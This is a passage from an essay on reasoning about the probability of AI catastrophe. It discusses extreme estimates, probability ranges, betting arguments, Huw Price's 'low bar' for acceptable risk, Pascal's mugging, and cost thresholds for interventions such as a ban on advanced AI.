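An estimate of 80% is only 4:1 in odds, which isn't extreme by the standards of Yampolskiy or Narayanan. Sempere was objecting to how people reach such estimates, and a simple example suggests that this is the only sensible thing to object to. Suppose someone says there is a 99% chance that human-level AI will arrive tomorrow, and a listener objects because the number is extreme. The speaker then says there is a 49.5% chance both that human-level AI will arrive tomorrow and that a coin he is about to toss will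 land heads. The new number is moderate, but the claim is just as foolish because it rests on the same 99% estimate.

A rule that shrinks estimates toward 50% would barely change the second claim's 49.5%. Yet if the true chance of human-level AI tomorrow is one in a million, that figure is too high by a factor of hundreds of thousands, as the 99% was. Some extreme estimates are also correct. The chance that a fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row is about one in a million, and research on overconfidence is no reason to raise it. Doubt about an estimate should therefore depend on the reasoning behind it, not on how high or low it is.

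The objection matters in practice because some published estimates are built this way. Moderating only extreme numbers would leave Soares's ten-year figure unchanged, even though it rests on his near-certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone if it arrived. It is better to ask for the parts of an estimate and apply any doubt to the part it concerns. For example, if the chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years is 52%, doubts that lower the conditional probability from 99% to 70% would reduce the ten-year figure from 51% to 36%.

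How extreme an estimate is still matters. A reader who knows only the stated probability has to judge it by how often such statements have been right. In the quiz experiments, answers given at odds of a million to one were right about 90% of the time. A more extreme estimate also leaves less room for a mistake in the argument. Extremity is therefore a good reason to inspect the reasoning, but the size of the correction should depend on what the inspection finds.

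### Reporting a range

People who think no single number can express their ignorance sometimes give a range instead. Philosophers call this having imprecise probabilities. The person holds a set of credences, say everything from 0.01% to 1%, and regards each as compatible with her evidence. She declines to name a best estimate or to average the range into one, unlike Ord, whose factor of 3 surrounds a best estimate.

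Bets can give the range a practical meaning. If a ticket pays $1 when some event happens, she would buy it for less than a hundredth of a cent and sell it for more than one cent. Between those prices, she would do neither.

Perhaps the most charitable reading of radical agnosticism is that it gives a range of probabilities, from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. This avoids the arbitrary 50% and lets someone distinguish a coin she has tossed a thousand times from a question she barely understands. But a radical agnostic with that range can't call extinction a distant possibility, as Cowen does, because most of the range is too high to count as distant.

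A policymaker who estimates the risk as a range may have trouble using it to make decisions. Suppose a $10 billion program would cut the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. The program is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.1%. If her range is 3% to 30%, the expected benefit is between $300 billion and $3 trillion, so she can approve the program without narrowing the range. If her range is 0.01% to 1%, the expected benefit is between $1 billion and $100 billion, so she can't tell whether it exceeds the cost. She could always use the upper end out of caution, but she would then make the same choice here as someone who believed the risk was 1%, and she would have to defend that figure.

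Declining to choose a single probability can also cost her a guaranteed profit. In an example adapted from the philosopher Adam Elga, she gives a range of 10% to 80% for the probability that somebody will build a superintelligence by 2040. One bet pays her $15 if this doesn't happen and costs her $10 if it does, so it is worth taking if the probability is below 60%. A second bet pays her $15 if it happens and costs her $10 if it doesn't, so it is worth taking if the probability is above 40%. Her range permits her to refuse both bets, even though taking both would guarantee her a profit of $5. Anyone with a single credence would have accepted at least one.

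Someone who starts with a wide range also learns slowly. If new evidence multiplies the odds by ten, a range of 0.01% to 1% becomes one of about 0.1% to 9%. Both ends have risen, but in log-odds they are as far apart as before. Someone humble enough to start with a range of 0% to 100% can never learn anything about the risk, because no evidence can move either end.

### Price's low bar

For some decisions a rough range is enough. Huw Price, a philosopher and a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and attend to the harm AI does today.

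Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers had warned that the seals in its booster rockets might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price thinks commercial aviation is a better standard. It has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. For 8 billion people, that risk amounts to 800 expected deaths, close to the 1,000 that Ord and colleagues supposed society might tolerate from a particle collider.

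Price adds that the burden of proof should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Criminal courts put it on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad, and emergency rooms admit many people with harmless chest pain to avoid sending home one who is having a heart attack. He therefore puts the burden on those who want to set the risk from AI aside. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want to restrict AI, but neither choice is evidence that catastrophe is more or less probable.

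Nor is one bar right for every response. An action is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above:

cost of the action / (share of the risk it removes × size of the loss)

For the $10 billion program, that gives 0.1%. Suppose a worldwide ban on advanced AI would remove 80% of the risk but cost $20 trillion in lost benefits. With the same $100 trillion loss, the ban is worthwhile only if the probability is above 25%. Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, told Cowen in a comment reprinted on Marginal Revolution that most people who find the danger credible would agree that it deserves investigation, whether they put it at 10% or 90%. That is plausible for research, but on these figures a ban is worthwhile at 90% and not at 10%, so moderating an estimate still matters when the proposed remedy is expensive.

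A low bar might forbid almost anything. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $100 and says that otherwise he will use a secret machine to kill a trillion trillion people. Even if the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a billion billion, refusing him would result in a million expected deaths. If the victim finds the story less believable than that, the stranger can threaten more people.

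Price gives two answers. One is to consider the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, which lets us dismiss the stranger's threat. The other is that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are "very far from tiny", so the problem doesn't arise. The second answer depends on the disputed estimates, but it doesn't require 5% to be accurate. It only requires that the risk not be so small that it resembles the stranger's threat, and someone who denies that would have to be extraordinarily sure of her reasons.

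A more practical difficulty is that AI isn't the only alleged catastrophe that might be likely enough to justify drastic action. In his review, Alexander lists falling sperm counts, collapsing birth rates, dying insects and sudden shifts in the climate, among others. Experts on each may say that nobody can be more than 90% sure the experts are wrong, and that even a 5% or 10% risk justifies changing everything. Most people respond by waiting for firmer evidence, which has sometimes been wise. Fear of overpopulation led to the forced sterilization of millions of people, and a more serious worldwide response would have been far worse. But waiting was a mistake in the weeks when Covid was still confined to China and the media dismissed a pandemic as speculative.

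Alexander concedes that he has no simple rule for telling the two kinds of case apart. He thinks the world spends too little on preventing catastrophes in general, and that AI deserves more concern than sperm counts, partly because people may not be able to correct a mistake after building something much smarter than themselves. Cowen could reply that a low bar applies to delay as well, since he thinks AI might help with other existential risks. If it could prevent a deadly pandemic, postponing AI would also carry a small chance of an enormous loss. Anyone deciding whether to slow AI down would then have to compare two uncertain probabilities, because both risks are above the low bar.
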